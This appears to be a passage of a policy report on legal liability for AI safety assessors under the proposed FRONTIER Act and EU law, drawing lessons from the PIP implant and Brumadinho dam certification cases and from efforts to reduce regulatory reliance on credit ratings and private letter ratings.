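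On the natural reading, an IVO's liability can fall sharply when an accident gets larger. Suppose the agent attacks 50 hospitals in one incident, seriously injuring one patient and causing $10 million of losses at each. The IVO has no immunity, so claims against it could reach $500 million before counting the patients' injuries. If the attack does the same to a fifty-first hospital, the number of injured people passes 50 and the IVO becomes immune from every hospital's claim. Each patient would then have to prove willful misconduct.

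Combined with the limits of negligent undertaking, this immunity could also protect the IVO from liability for both small and large harms. In the case with one patient, the IVO can be sued, but it can argue that it undertook only to assess catastrophic risk, not to protect anyone from smaller accidents. The IVO is then immune from liability for a disaster large enough to fall clearly within that task.

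The immunity protects licensed IVOs but not the auditors who check whether large developers comply with their own frameworks. Whether it protects subcontractors is unclear. A laboratory that runs an IVO's biological tests would "stand in the place of" the IVO and take on its obligations, but the immunity clause mentions only the IVO. Victims of a pandemic might therefore be able to sue the laboratory but not the IVO that hired it.

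#### The developer's own liability

The bill gives developers no safe harbour, and a favourable assessment creates no presumption in their favour. The injured patient could sue the developer under ordinary state law. The developer could offer the IVO's report as evidence that it had taken care, but an unfavourable report would help the patient.

Preemption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law, could block such claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked a patient's state-law claims over the device's design and labelling. The statute forbade additional state "requirements", and the Court read that word to include duties that judges and juries enforce through damages. The FRONTIER Act similarly forbids states to impose new "requirements" on developers about outside verification and some related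 subjects. A developer might therefore argue that a jury can't fault it for choosing a weak assessor or disclosing too little.

However, the bill preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, as Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms in its summary. Ordinary negligence law is one example, so the patient's claim should survive, although a sentence expressly preserving lawsuits for damages would make that certain.

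The federal government would be hard to sue. It has consented to many negligence suits since 1946, but not to suits over decisions that involve policy judgement, and choosing not to issue an emergency order would nearly always be such a decision. A suit may still proceed in the narrow case where officials skipped a step the law required. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a family sued after a licensed polio vaccine gave their baby polio. The Supreme Court let the suit continue because the family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving required test data. A victim could try the same argument if the Under Secretary licensed an IVO without making the findings the bill requires.

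The FRONTIER Act would therefore leave a liability gap in the strict sense only if a court found that the developer had been careful, or if the damage exceeded the developer's assets. Concentrating liability on the developer isn't unreasonable, since the developer controls the system and earns most of the money from it. But the same clause seems to stop a developer that has paid the victims from recovering a share from a careless IVO, which leaves the IVO with little to lose financially from the worst outcomes.

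### European law

The example has to change for Europe, because no notified body approves a frontier model sold on its own. Suppose instead that the attacking AI is part of a medical device used in another hospital, and that a notified body assessed the device before sale.

The patient's best claim is against the manufacturer under the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

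A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove the defect, the causal link or both, the court must presume whatever the patient shows is likely. A certificate does not protect the manufacturer from disclosure orders or these presumptions. The manufacturer can usually avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and this defence may become common in AI cases.

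The hospital gets nothing under the directive, which compensates only natural persons and excludes property used solely for professional purposes. It would have to sue under national law and would probably have to prove fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some fault-based claims easier, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The Product Liability Directive does not include notified bodies in its list of liable businesses. The AI Act requires them to hold "appropriate" liability insurance for their assessments, unless their member state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself, but it sets no minimum amount of cover. The insurance pays only if the notified body is liable to the victim, and the Act does not establish when it is. National courts have to decide that, and they have already given conflicting answers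 in cases about breast implants.

Claims against European governments are also difficult. In *Peter Paul* (2004), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU rules on banking supervision did not entitle depositors to damages for inadequate supervision. A court might reach the same conclusion about the authorities that supervise notified bodies.

### Two wrong certificates

#### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Surgeons put them into hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. The company collapsed after French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, so the women looked for somebody else to sue. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, had assessed PIP's quality system as its notified body.

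TÜV Rheinland visited the manufacturer eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It never checked business records or had the implants tested. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that invoices and delivery notes would have revealed that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone.

In its *Schmitt* judgment of February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court added that EU rules on devices were meant to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a negligent notified body must compensate them.

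Schmitt lost in June 2017, when Germany's Federal Court of Justice found that TÜV Rheinland had not breached its duties, since nothing had given it reason to suspect the fraud. In a 2020 case brought by a health insurer, the same court held that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients under German law, and sent the case back to a lower court.

A French commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In May 2021, the Paris court of appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, in a case involving about 2,700 women. Since then, the dispute has largely been about which women qualify for compensation and how much each should receive. TÜV Rheinland has always maintained that PIP deceived it too.

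Courts reached different results even though the same firm had applied the same EU directive to the same factory. A victim of a badly assessed AI system could face similar uncertainty. The EU responded to the scandal by requiring notified bodies to make unannounced visits to makers of medical devices. The AI Act requires periodic audits of AI developers that use a notified body, but does not require any of these audits to be unannounced.

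PIP had liability insurance with Allianz, but the policy covered only harm in France. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice declined to extend it to a woman treated in Germany, because EU law did not regulate such insurance for device makers. A law that requires AI assessors to buy insurance should therefore specify the amount and the countries covered.

Women also had trouble getting compensation from the French state. In 2019, an administrative court in Montreuil found that the national medicines agency had been too slow to act on warnings in 2009. The woman who sued received nothing because she had got her implants before then.

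#### Brumadinho and TÜV SÜD

On 25 January 2019 a mining-waste dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. Brazilian rules required a declaration twice a year that such a dam was stable, and the authorities would close a dam without one. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, another German certification firm, had signed the declarations for this dam in June and September 2018.

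TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated that the dam's safety factor, the ratio of its strength to the forces on it, was 1.09. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. Brazilian prosecutors allege that Vale had dropped another consultancy, Tractebel, which would not certify the dam on such figures. One TÜV SÜD engineer told police that a Vale manager had asked whether the firm was going to sign, which he took as a threat to its contract.

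The dam case is the closest real parallel to shopping for assessors under a hardwired safety rule. The dam's owner chose and paid the certifier, and the certifier knew that refusing to certify the dam would shut it down.

Vale agreed in 2021 to pay about $7 billion to repair the damage and compensate the region, so the disaster left no liability gap in the strict sense. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. Brazilian prosecutors charged 16 people at the two companies with homicide and both companies with environmental crimes. By the end of 2025, nearly seven years after the collapse, no criminal court had reached a verdict, and victims' civil claims against TÜV SÜD were still before a court in Munich.

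Neither certifier had statutory immunity, yet the threat of lawsuits did not make either of them careful enough. This is probably due in part to delay, since a manager who wants to keep a client this year may not worry much about a judgment ten years away. The certifier's liability still mattered greatly in the PIP case, because the manufacturer was bankrupt and there was no other substantial business left to sue.

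### Whether assessors need immunity

Supporters of immunity can argue that without it nobody would do the work. Suppose an IVO earns $20 million a year from a developer and has a one in 1,000 chance each year of carelessly contributing to a $100 billion disaster. Its expected liability is $100 million a year, five times its income. No insurer would sell it $100 billion of cover. Sensible firms would stay out of the market, leaving it to firms with too little to lose for liability to deter them.

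After a catastrophe, lawyers would sue every organisation connected with the model, including careful assessors, and legal costs could ruin a nonprofit assessor even if it won.

On this view, government supervision can replace lawsuits. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that IVOs will have to "deliver rigorous results or be stripped of" their licences. He adds that no developer wants an assessor that is known to be slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. The threat of losing a licence is serious, but the argument about developers is weaker, because a lenient assessor can offer speed and low prices.

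The risk of enormous claims is a good reason to limit an assessor's liability, but not to abolish it. There are at least three ways to limit it.

If the law capped the IVO's liability at $200 million, its expected cost in the example would fall to $200,000 a year, or 1% of its income. Victims of the disaster would lose little, since an assessor of that size could never have paid $100 billion. The assessor would keep most of its incentive to be careful, because a firm worth $200 million cannot lose more than that. Germany caps the liability of listed companies' auditors for ordinary negligence at €16 million per audit, but the cap does not apply to deliberate breaches of duty.

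Under the cap in the example, victims would receive 0.2% of their losses from the assessor, so they would still need the developer or a public fund to pay the rest.

**Compulsory insurance.** American nuclear law combines compulsory insurance with a cap on liability. Each operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of cover. If an accident causes more damage than that, all the operators contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress created the first version in 1957, when private insurers would not cover a major accident in full and companies hesitated to build reactors. AI assessors could form a similar pool, but there are far fewer of them and most are small, so developers would probably have to fund it.

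A 2002 law on anti-terrorism technology is closer in scale to the assessors' problem. A company whose product the Department of Homeland Security has approved must carry insurance, and its liability for a terrorist attack is capped at the amount of coverage the department requires. The law also takes into account how much insurance is available at a reasonable price. A similar law could make AI assessors insurable while still allowing victims to sue. It would not suit nonprofits that publish research for free, unless it exempted them or someone else paid the premiums.

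Legislators could grant immunity only to assessors that followed their approved methods, disclosed their limits and met their legal duties, leaving all others open to ordinary claims. The FRONTIER Act already contains most of the necessary wording, but uses it differently. Under the Act, compliance is a complete defense against an accusation of willful misconduct, but an assessor that failed to comply still keeps its immunity unless the victim proves something much worse than carelessness.

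A careful assessor would usually win a negligence case anyway, so this kind of immunity would mainly save it time and legal costs. That could be enough to keep small assessors in business. But assessors might do only what the list of duties required. A duty to investigate signs of trouble, like the one in the *Schmitt* judgment, would reduce that risk, though judges would then have to decide what counted as a sign.

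A law could combine these options, for example by capping liability for ordinary carelessness, requiring insurance up to the cap and removing the cap for dishonesty. Assessors would still have the predictable costs that supporters of immunity want, and a hospital could sue an assessor that lied. The FRONTIER Act would prevent such a suit in the largest disasters.

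## How regulators removed credit ratings from their rules

If a law gives private assessments too much force, a later legislature can take that force away. After the 2008 crisis, the US Congress ordered federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. The agencies took almost thirteen years to finish, and the order did not cover state insurance regulators, who still use ratings.

### What Congress ordered

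The Dodd-Frank Act became law on 21 July 2010. Section 939 removed references to credit ratings from several existing laws, effective two years later. Some of the edits changed little more than the wording. In a law about the World Bank, for example, Congress replaced "credit rating" with "credit-worthiness", according to the text in University of Cincinnati College of Law's *Section 939*.

Section 939A gave every federal agency a year to find its regulations that required an assessment of creditworthiness or mentioned ratings. Each agency then had to remove "any reference to or requirement of reliance on credit ratings" and substitute whatever standard it thought appropriate (U.S. Code). The Federal Reserve found 46 references in its rules, according to UNSW's *Federal Reserve Board Report to Congress on Credit Ratings*.

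Most of Dodd-Frank added rules and offices. Mollengarden points out in *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self-Reliance* that Section 939A is unusual because it required agencies to remove text, without specifying what should replace it. In 2010 regulators could not judge every bond themselves, so most gave the job to the firms they regulated. They usually replaced ratings with a general standard, such as a low risk of default, which the firm had to apply itself and be ready to defend to its supervisor.

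### Three rules before and after

| Rule | Old test | New test | Who applies it now | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds a national bank may buy | One of the top four grades from two agencies, or from one if only one had rated the bond | Low risk of default, with full and timely repayment expected | The bank | June 2012 |
| Rule 2a-7, on money-market funds | One of the top two short-term grades, plus minimal credit risk | Minimal credit risk | The fund's board or its delegate | September 2015 |
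| Regulation M, on trading during a bond sale | Investment grade from at least one agency | A modelled default probability of 0.055% or less over twelve months | The lead bank selling the bonds | June 2023 |

#### Bank investments

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which had directed banks to use the rating manuals in 1936, acted first. OCC's *Alternatives to the Use of External Credit Ratings* (2012) contains the final rule, which took effect in January 2013, two and a half years after the Act. A bank must now determine for itself that a bond's issuer has an "adequate capacity" to make its payments over the life of the bond. For a bond backed by a pool of loans, the bank should give more weight to the loans and the rules for distributing the cash than to the company that is technically the issuer.

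Banks may still consult ratings, but two good ratings are no longer enough on their own. Banks must also do their own research, and more of it for more complicated bonds.

The OCC wrote that it did not mean to change the substance of the standard, because its guidance had always told banks not to rely on ratings alone. That is hard to reconcile with the old definition, under which two good ratings did make a bond investment grade. Banks and trade groups worried about the cost of the extra research, especially for small institutions. The OCC replied that most banks should already be doing it. It also let them use analysis bought from others, including the rating agencies' projections of how bonds would perform in a bad economy. A small bank can probably comply while still relying heavily on Moody's or S&P, as long as it can show some analysis of its own.

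#### Money-market funds

The SEC took longer to remove ratings from Rule 2a-7, where it had expanded their use in 1991. It proposed removing them in 2008, 2011 and 2014, then did so in September 2015 and gave funds until October 2016 to comply.

Under the old rule, a fund could generally buy only short-term debt with one of the two highest grades, or unrated debt of similar quality, and its board also had to find that the debt carried minimal credit risk. The SEC dropped the grade requirement and kept the credit risk finding. A board, or whoever it delegates the work to, now has to consider the issuer's finances, its sources of cash, its ability to cope with bad events and the strength of its industry. The 2014 draft would have required an "exceptionally strong capacity" to repay, but the SEC left those words out of the final rule.

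Removing ratings made the rule somewhat less precise. Since 2010, a fund could put no more than 3% of its assets in debt with the second-best grade. Without grades, the rule had no definition of that debt, so regulators dropped the limit too. The reporting rules still refer to ratings in one place, where they require a fund to disclose any that its board took into account.

#### Regulation M

Regulation M stops companies and banks that are selling securities from trading in them to push up the price. It used to exempt investment-grade bonds, which are harder to manipulate because buyers value them mainly for their yield. The SEC replaced that exemption in June 2023, on its third attempt in 15 years, according to Davis Polk's *SEC removes references to credit ratings from Regulation M* (2023). The SEC (2023) called this the "sixth and final" of its rule changes under section 939A.

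The new exemption covers ordinary bonds whose issuer has at most a 0.055% chance of defaulting over the next twelve months, or roughly one in 1,800. The lead manager of the sale calculates this chance with a "structural credit risk model", which uses the company's balance sheet to estimate how likely its value is to fall below the point at which it misses payments. The lead manager must put the result in writing, and the broker-dealers that rely on it must keep the record for three years.

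The lead manager may use any commercially or publicly available model of this type. If one model gives 0.05% and another 0.07%, the manager has an obvious reason to prefer the first, so shopping for models could replace shopping for ratings. The SEC apparently saw this danger, since it hoped the record-keeping would deter banks from adjusting their estimates. Moody's has long sold a model of this general kind, and some of the reliance on its ratings may have moved to another of its products.

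Bonds backed by pools of loans got a different replacement. The exemption covers them if they qualify for a fast type of registration called shelf registration, which required an investment-grade rating until 2014. The SEC (2014) then replaced the rating test with new criteria. Among other things, the issuer's chief executive must sign a certification about the deal, and an independent reviewer must examine the loans if too many go bad. These criteria make carelessness riskier for the seller without requiring anyone to grade the bond.

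#### Whether the judgement only changed hands

A common criticism is that removing ratings only moved the judgement from rating agencies to firms with their own incentives. The new texts partly support this. A bank that wants a higher yield now decides whether a high-yielding bond is safe enough, and a lead manager that wants an exemption now estimates the number that determines whether it qualifies. Since December 2013, broker-dealers have also used their own written policies to decide whether a bond qualifies for the smaller haircut under the net capital rule, for which the SEC created the NRSRO label in 1975.

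The change still had some value. Banks no longer need a rating to satisfy the rules when they buy a bond, so agencies can't sell them that regulatory licence. A downgrade no longer makes a bond ineligible automatically, so cliff effects should be milder. A bank that misjudges a bond usually loses its own money, and it must justify the purchase to an examiner on grounds other than a AAA rating.

The last of these replies fails for Regulation M, because the lead manager is selling the bonds. It would fail for AI as well. If a legislature grew unhappy with outside assessments and required each developer to determine for itself that its model's risk was low, the developer would be more like the lead manager than like a bank judging its own investments, because it wants to sell the product and other people would bear much of the harm from a mistake.

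Ratings also remained in use wherever section 939A did not apply. Private contracts and investment mandates still refer to them. When the pandemic froze the bond market in spring 2020, the Federal Reserve offered to buy corporate bonds, generally on the condition that the issuer had held an investment-grade rating from a major agency shortly before the programme began. Section 939A did not cover this condition because it was a term of an emergency programme, not a regulation. The Federal Reserve had days to act and used the ratings that already existed, for much the same reason as the Comptroller did in 1931.

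### Rule 436(g) and the Ford Credit letter

Congress also wanted to hold the rating agencies liable for bad ratings. It made securities-fraud cases against them easier to begin and exposed them to liability as experts, but the second change failed within a day.

A company that sells securities to the public must file a registration statement with the SEC. If the statement includes an expert's opinion, such as an accountant's report on the company's books, the expert must consent in writing. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 then lets investors sue the expert if that part of the statement is false or misleading. To defend itself, the expert has to prove that it made a reasonable investigation and had good grounds to believe what it wrote, and investors don't have to prove that it was careless.

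The SEC's Rule 436(g) had exempted the recognised rating agencies from all this since the early 1980s, until section 939G of Dodd-Frank provided that the rule "shall have no force or effect".

In the week before this took effect, the major agencies announced that they would not consent, according to Hamilton (2011). Ordinary companies could deal with that by leaving ratings out of their documents. Issuers of asset-backed securities could not, because of how two rules now fitted together:

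1. If the sale of an asset-backed bond depended on its getting a certain rating, SEC rules required the offering documents to disclose the rating and the agency.
2. After section 939G, the documents could include a rating only with the agency's consent.
3. The agencies refused, so no issuer whose sale depended on a rating could obey both rules.

S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS all withdrew their ratings from public offering documents (Asset Securitization Report, *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*). The first deal to stall was a $1.082 billion issue backed by car loans from Ford Motor Credit, the carmaker's lending business, according to Morgan Lewis' *Dodd-Frank Act's Impact on Rating Agencies* (2010). On 22 July, the day after the Dodd-Frank Act was signed, Ford asked the SEC's staff for relief.

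The staff answered the same day with a no-action letter, a promise not to recommend enforcement against conduct that may break a rule. The letter allowed issuers of asset-backed securities to leave ratings out of their documents for six months. Ford sold its bonds before the end of the month.

The SEC's *Regulation AB Item 1120* (2010), a second letter to Ford dated 23 November, extended the relief "pending further notice". The agencies were still refusing, and the staff wrote that without an extension nobody could sell registered asset-backed securities. The staff added that registration itself protects investors. Issuers shut out of the public market could have turned to private sales, where buyers get fewer legal protections, so insisting on the agencies' liability might have left some investors worse off.

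The letters did not revive Rule 436(g), so an agency that consented would still have been liable, but issuers no longer needed its consent. The agencies kept rating the bonds, investors kept reading the ratings elsewhere, and the ratings stayed out of the one document that would have made the agencies liable as experts.

Massachusetts's attorney general complained in March 2011 that the SEC could have taken other options, such as recognising new agencies willing to accept the liability. Ten organisations and individuals, including Frank Partnoy, signed Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022), which argued that the relief contradicted the clear intent of Congress. The relief, originally granted for six months, was still in place almost thirteen years later, in June 2023, when a commissioner suggested in the SEC's *Statement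 on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M* that the agency could review it.

#### Requiring an assessor and making it liable

When a law requires an assessment, the assessors can stop an industry by refusing to work. If the law also makes them liable, they have a reason to refuse, and officials then have to drop either the requirement or the liability. The SEC's staff dropped the disclosure requirement, which also removed the liability.

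An AI law could produce the same standoff if it barred developers from releasing a model without a licensed assessor's report and made assessors liable for any harm unless they could show they had taken care to prevent it. Very few organisations can do these assessments. If they all refused, a developer with a finished model would go to the regulator much as Ford did, and the regulator would face great pressure to make an exception. The FRONTIER Act avoids a standoff by granting assessors immunity before any of them refuse.

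But a law can require an assessor and make it liable. Public companies must have their accounts audited, and their auditors consent to be named as experts and accept liability under section 11. Rating agencies could refuse consent more easily because they could still sell the same rating for use outside the registration statement, while an accountant that withholds consent loses the client. The agencies' potential liability was also large for the work involved. Section 11 limits damages to the price of the securities, which for Ford's issue was over $1 billion. If an agency charged $500,000 for the rating, which is only a guess, its potential liability was more than 2,000 times its fee.

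Timing probably mattered too, because the liability took effect all at once, before insurers could price it, agencies could raise their fees or a new agency could offer to consent. The SEC gave way on the first day, so nobody learned how long the agencies would have kept refusing as they lost business. A legislature that wanted to require assessments and also hold assessors liable could cap the liability, phase it in and decide beforehand who does the assessments if private firms refuse.

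### Europe's softer approach

In October 2010, three months after Dodd-Frank, the Financial Stability Board issued non-binding principles for reducing reliance on ratings. The board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the largest economies, asked authorities to remove or replace references to ratings in laws and rules wherever possible. The principles were aimed mainly at "mechanistic" reliance, in which a firm or regulator acts on a rating without thinking about it. A bank could still use a rating as one input among several.

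The European Union wrote similar ideas into law in 2013, in the same amendments that let investors sue rating agencies. Banks, insurers and funds had to make their own credit assessments, and the EU's financial supervisors had to review their guidelines for references that encouraged mechanistic reliance on ratings. The European Commission was to review EU law, aiming to delete all references to ratings for regulatory purposes by 1 January 2020 if it found suitable alternatives.

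Because of the proviso, ratings stayed in the bank capital rules after the date passed. When the EU revised those rules in 2024, it kept the ratings and told banks to check them.

Chapman and Cutler contrast the Basel Committee's international standards for bank capital, in which ratings are an important part of setting risk weights, with section 939A, which keeps ratings out of American federal rules. Since 2017 the standards have had one method for countries that allow ratings and another for countries that don't. Under the first, a bank that looks into a borrower may conclude that it needs more capital than the rating implies, but never less. This is a sensible safeguard against ratings that are too generous.

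American regulators found no good substitute either, at least for company loans. Their 2013 capital rules gave nearly all such loans the same risk weight, so a $100 million loan to the strongest company in the country required as much capital as one to a weak company. Rating agencies cannot inflate a flat weight, but it gives banks a reason to make risky loans, which earn more interest without requiring more capital. For securitisations, the regulators instead wrote a formula based on the capital charge on the underlying loans, the share of those loans in trouble and the bond's place in the order in which investors take losses. This is one of the few cases in which officials took the judgement back from the agencies, and it worked because the inputs were numbers that banks could look up.

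### Studies of the effects

The best-known evidence on replacing ratings comes from a change that began in 2009, before Dodd-Frank. American insurers held large amounts of mortgage bonds that agencies had downgraded, and under the existing rules their capital requirements were about to rise sharply. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the states coordinate their insurance rules, stopped using ratings for these bonds. It hired the investment firm Pimco to estimate losses on residential mortgage bonds, and later Pimco's competitor BlackRock to do the same for commercial ones. The regulator paid the firms, so insurers could not shop for a lenient assessor.

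Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory reform and risk-taking*, found no sign that Pimco or BlackRock, which also trade such bonds, exploited their position. But in 2012 insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for these securities, 81% less than the $19.36 billion they would have needed under the old system.

Part of the reason was that the new rule compared the estimated loss with the value at which the insurer carried the bond. Suppose an insurer had written a $100 bond down to $60, and the model estimated that the bond would pay $65. No further loss was expected, so the insurer got the lowest capital charge. But $65 was an average over many possible outcomes, and insurers hold capital to cover worse-than-average outcomes.

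In later work with Farzad Saidi, Becker and Opp found that insurers became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage bonds than other downgraded bonds. One benefit was fewer forced sales at low prices, but the researchers also found that insurers bought more of the new, riskier mortgage bonds. Although the NAIC had fixed the conflict of interest that critics of the rating agencies complained about most, its rule gave less protection than before. An AI law could go wrong in the same way if it provided for independent assessors but set a generous threshold for acting on their results.

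In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang (2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after July 2010 and found no improvement in accuracy. Agencies had become harsher, and the odds that a bond was rated below investment grade were about 1.2 times what they had been, allowing for the condition of the companies. Agencies also gave more false warnings, meaning low ratings for companies that did not default within a year, and bond prices reacted less to downgrades.

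Dimitrov and colleagues think the agencies were protecting their reputations. If the agencies had only stopped inflating their grades, a downgrade should have carried at least as much information as before. But an agency widely suspected of leniency can repair its reputation by grading harshly, even where that isn't justified, and investors then learn less from a low grade. The effect was stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share and Moody's and S&P therefore had more reputation to protect.

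The study can't separate the effects of the Act's provisions, which exposed agencies to lawsuits and closer supervision at the same time as they required regulators to remove ratings from their rules. It also covers corporate bonds, whose ratings had held up much better in the crisis than those of mortgage securities. Still, it is a reason not to assume that fear of penalties makes an assessor accurate. An AI assessor in the same position might attach serious warnings to every model, and officials would soon stop reading them.

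### Insurers and private ratings

Credit ratings remain in American insurance rules. States regulate insurers, and section 939A binds only federal agencies. The NAIC has analysts who can examine bonds themselves, but since 2003 insurers have not had to submit bonds rated by a recognised agency (Insurance Journal, 2003). The rating directly determines the capital charge for those bonds.

A rating agency needs no qualification beyond NRSRO status for its ratings to count, so regulators are, in the words of NAIC staff, "relying on them with no oversight" (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026, *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims*).

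Insurers have recently turned to private letter ratings, which an agency discloses only to whoever pays for them. *Market Knows Best*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), reports that life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew tenfold to $478 billion in 2025, or 8% of the assets in their general accounts. According to S&P Global (2026), they bought nearly $30 billion of these bonds in the third quarter of 2025, 9.7% of all the bonds they acquired that quarter.

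#### Why insurers wanted them

Insurers say private ratings protect confidential information about borrowers. Drexler and Polacek tested this claim using a change in the capital rules. In 2017 the NAIC proposed replacing its six bond classes with a twenty-step scale, which took effect in 2021. Some insurers faced a much larger increase in required capital than others. If confidentiality were the motive, both groups should have taken up private ratings at about the same rate, but the insurers facing the larger increase took them up faster.

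The finer scale was supposed to make capital match risk more closely. It also made each step worth money, so a rating one notch too high became useful at points on the scale where it had made no difference before.

Insurers' new privately rated bonds yielded 1.26 percentage points more than publicly rated bonds of the same grade, after adjusting for other differences. That gap suggests that investors saw the private bonds as about three notches riskier. But a bond can also yield more because it is hard to sell, which ratings are not meant to measure, so Drexler and Polacek also looked at defaults. Judged by defaults, private ratings were about one notch too high overall and about three notches too high for investment-grade bonds. The sample covers only 2020 to 2025, so it contains few defaults and no long recession.

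Other estimates support the same conclusion. In 2024 the NAIC published figures on 109 securities that had switched from a grade by its own analysts to a private rating. The private grade was better for 97% of them, by an average of 2.74 notches, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). These bonds were not typical, because insurers have most reason to seek a private rating when the official grade is disappointing. The NAIC withdrew the figures after the industry objected and had not replaced them when The Royal Gazette covered the dispute.

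A study by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School concluded that private ratings systematically understate risk and that insurers may need as much as $4.5 billion more capital each year, according to Institutional Investor's *Study Says Life Insurers May Need $4.5B More Capital*. *Private Credit*, by KBRA, a rating agency with a commercial interest in the matter, disputes how the study interprets its evidence but accepts that private ratings deserve scrutiny. The extra capital is small compared with the $9.9 trillion of assets that ICLE's *Private Credit and Life-Insurer Solvency* gives for the whole sector, but the shortfall could matter a good deal to an insurer that has bought more privately rated bonds than most.

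Investors pay for private ratings, and these ratings are still inflated because the investors want lower capital charges. Thomas McGuire of Moody's described insurers in this position in 1995. This inflation complicates the usual complaint that ratings are inflated because issuers pay for them. It also strongly supports Partnoy's view that the legal reward for a high rating does damage of its own, whoever pays the assessor.

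#### The commissioners' response

The NAIC still uses ratings but has added checks. Since 2022, insurers have had to submit the report that explains each private rating. Since 2024, a bond without that report has counted as roughly CCC, with a capital charge of 23.8%.

The NAIC also adopted a procedure for challenging individual ratings. It was planned for January 2026, but KBRA has written that it was delayed. As Sonnichsen and colleagues describe the procedure, an official who finds a rating unreasonable takes it to a committee of NAIC analysts. If the committee agrees, insurers holding the bond have 45 days to send information and can ask for 45 more. The analysts then grade the bond themselves, and can ask for the rating's removal only if it differs from their grade by at least three notches. A group of state regulators makes the final decision after hearing from the insurer and, if the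 insurer wishes, the rating agency.

The NAIC expects to use this power only in the most egregious cases, and the three-notch test limits it to those. Most of the inflation that Drexler and Polacek measured is no larger than the three-notch threshold. A bond rated two notches too high would go unchallenged, and an agency that learns the threshold can inflate its ratings by just less than that.

A more ambitious plan would vet the agencies themselves and could lead the NAIC to refuse some agencies' ratings. *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the plan had drawn about 90 pages of objections by August 2026. S&P warned that comparing agencies with each other would encourage "herd behavior", because an agency whose ratings stood out would have to explain itself. S&P has an interest in the outcome, but its point is fair. Fitch wanted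 the NAIC to judge each agency by how the bonds it rated had performed. The think tank Pinpoint Policy Institute complained that the plan left words such as "reasonable" and "material" undefined and amounted to "unchecked discretion".

The NAIC put off any decision until it had revised the draft. In September it defended its record to Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had asked whether state supervision was keeping up with insurers' investments. In its reply, the NAIC cited its power to challenge private ratings (Claims Journal, *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*, 2026).

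Sonnichsen and colleagues describe all this as a move from "blind reliance" to "informed reliance". Informed reliance requires people who can tell when a rating is wrong. Fitch's test would require fewer experts, but it depends on a record of defaults, which members of the NAIC's working group acknowledged often doesn't exist for newer kinds of private credit.

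## Ways to use outside assessments without depending on them

State insurance commissioners are adding checks to rules that have relied on ratings for decades. Legislators writing AI laws can decide on such checks before the laws start relying on assessments. Supporters of private verification think assessors would stay honest if the government could revoke their licences. Critics doubt this because, under most proposals, developers would still choose and pay their assessors.

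### The case for licensed assessors

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed the fullest version of the idea, which she calls "regulatory markets". Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first circulated it as a plan for AI in December 2019. Anthropic would be a buyer in such a market, so it has a stake in the proposal, though that doesn't settle whether the argument is right.

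Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn a broad aim, such as preventing discrimination by hiring software, into technical requirements, and that AI changes faster than they can revise rules. Governments have mostly responded by leaving the details to industry standards bodies. Hadfield and Clark object that many of those details are value judgements. For example, one international standards document offers statistical measures of bias in AI, although the law otherwise leaves decisions about discrimination to judges, juries and regulators who answer to the public.

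Under their plan, the government decides what result it wants, perhaps a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every company in the field must hire one of them and may switch to another. Unlike an assessor, a private regulator can impose its own requirements and, if the government authorises it, collect fines. The government checks the results. For example, it might audit random samples of transactions from all the banks that one private regulator oversees, and suspend that regulator's licence if it finds too much money laundering.

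Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency, because the licence fixes the standard. They also hope the market will attract investment in new tools for overseeing AI, which they doubt the public sector would build.

Their example for frontier models is biological weapons. A group of experts would license companies to attack each model's protections. A company could get a licence only if its work justified "high confidence" that even state-of-the-art attacks would not help non-state actors, from lone individuals to terrorist organisations, produce bioterror toxins. The experts would decide what counted as high confidence, and would probably replace some of their judgements with measurements as knowledge improved.

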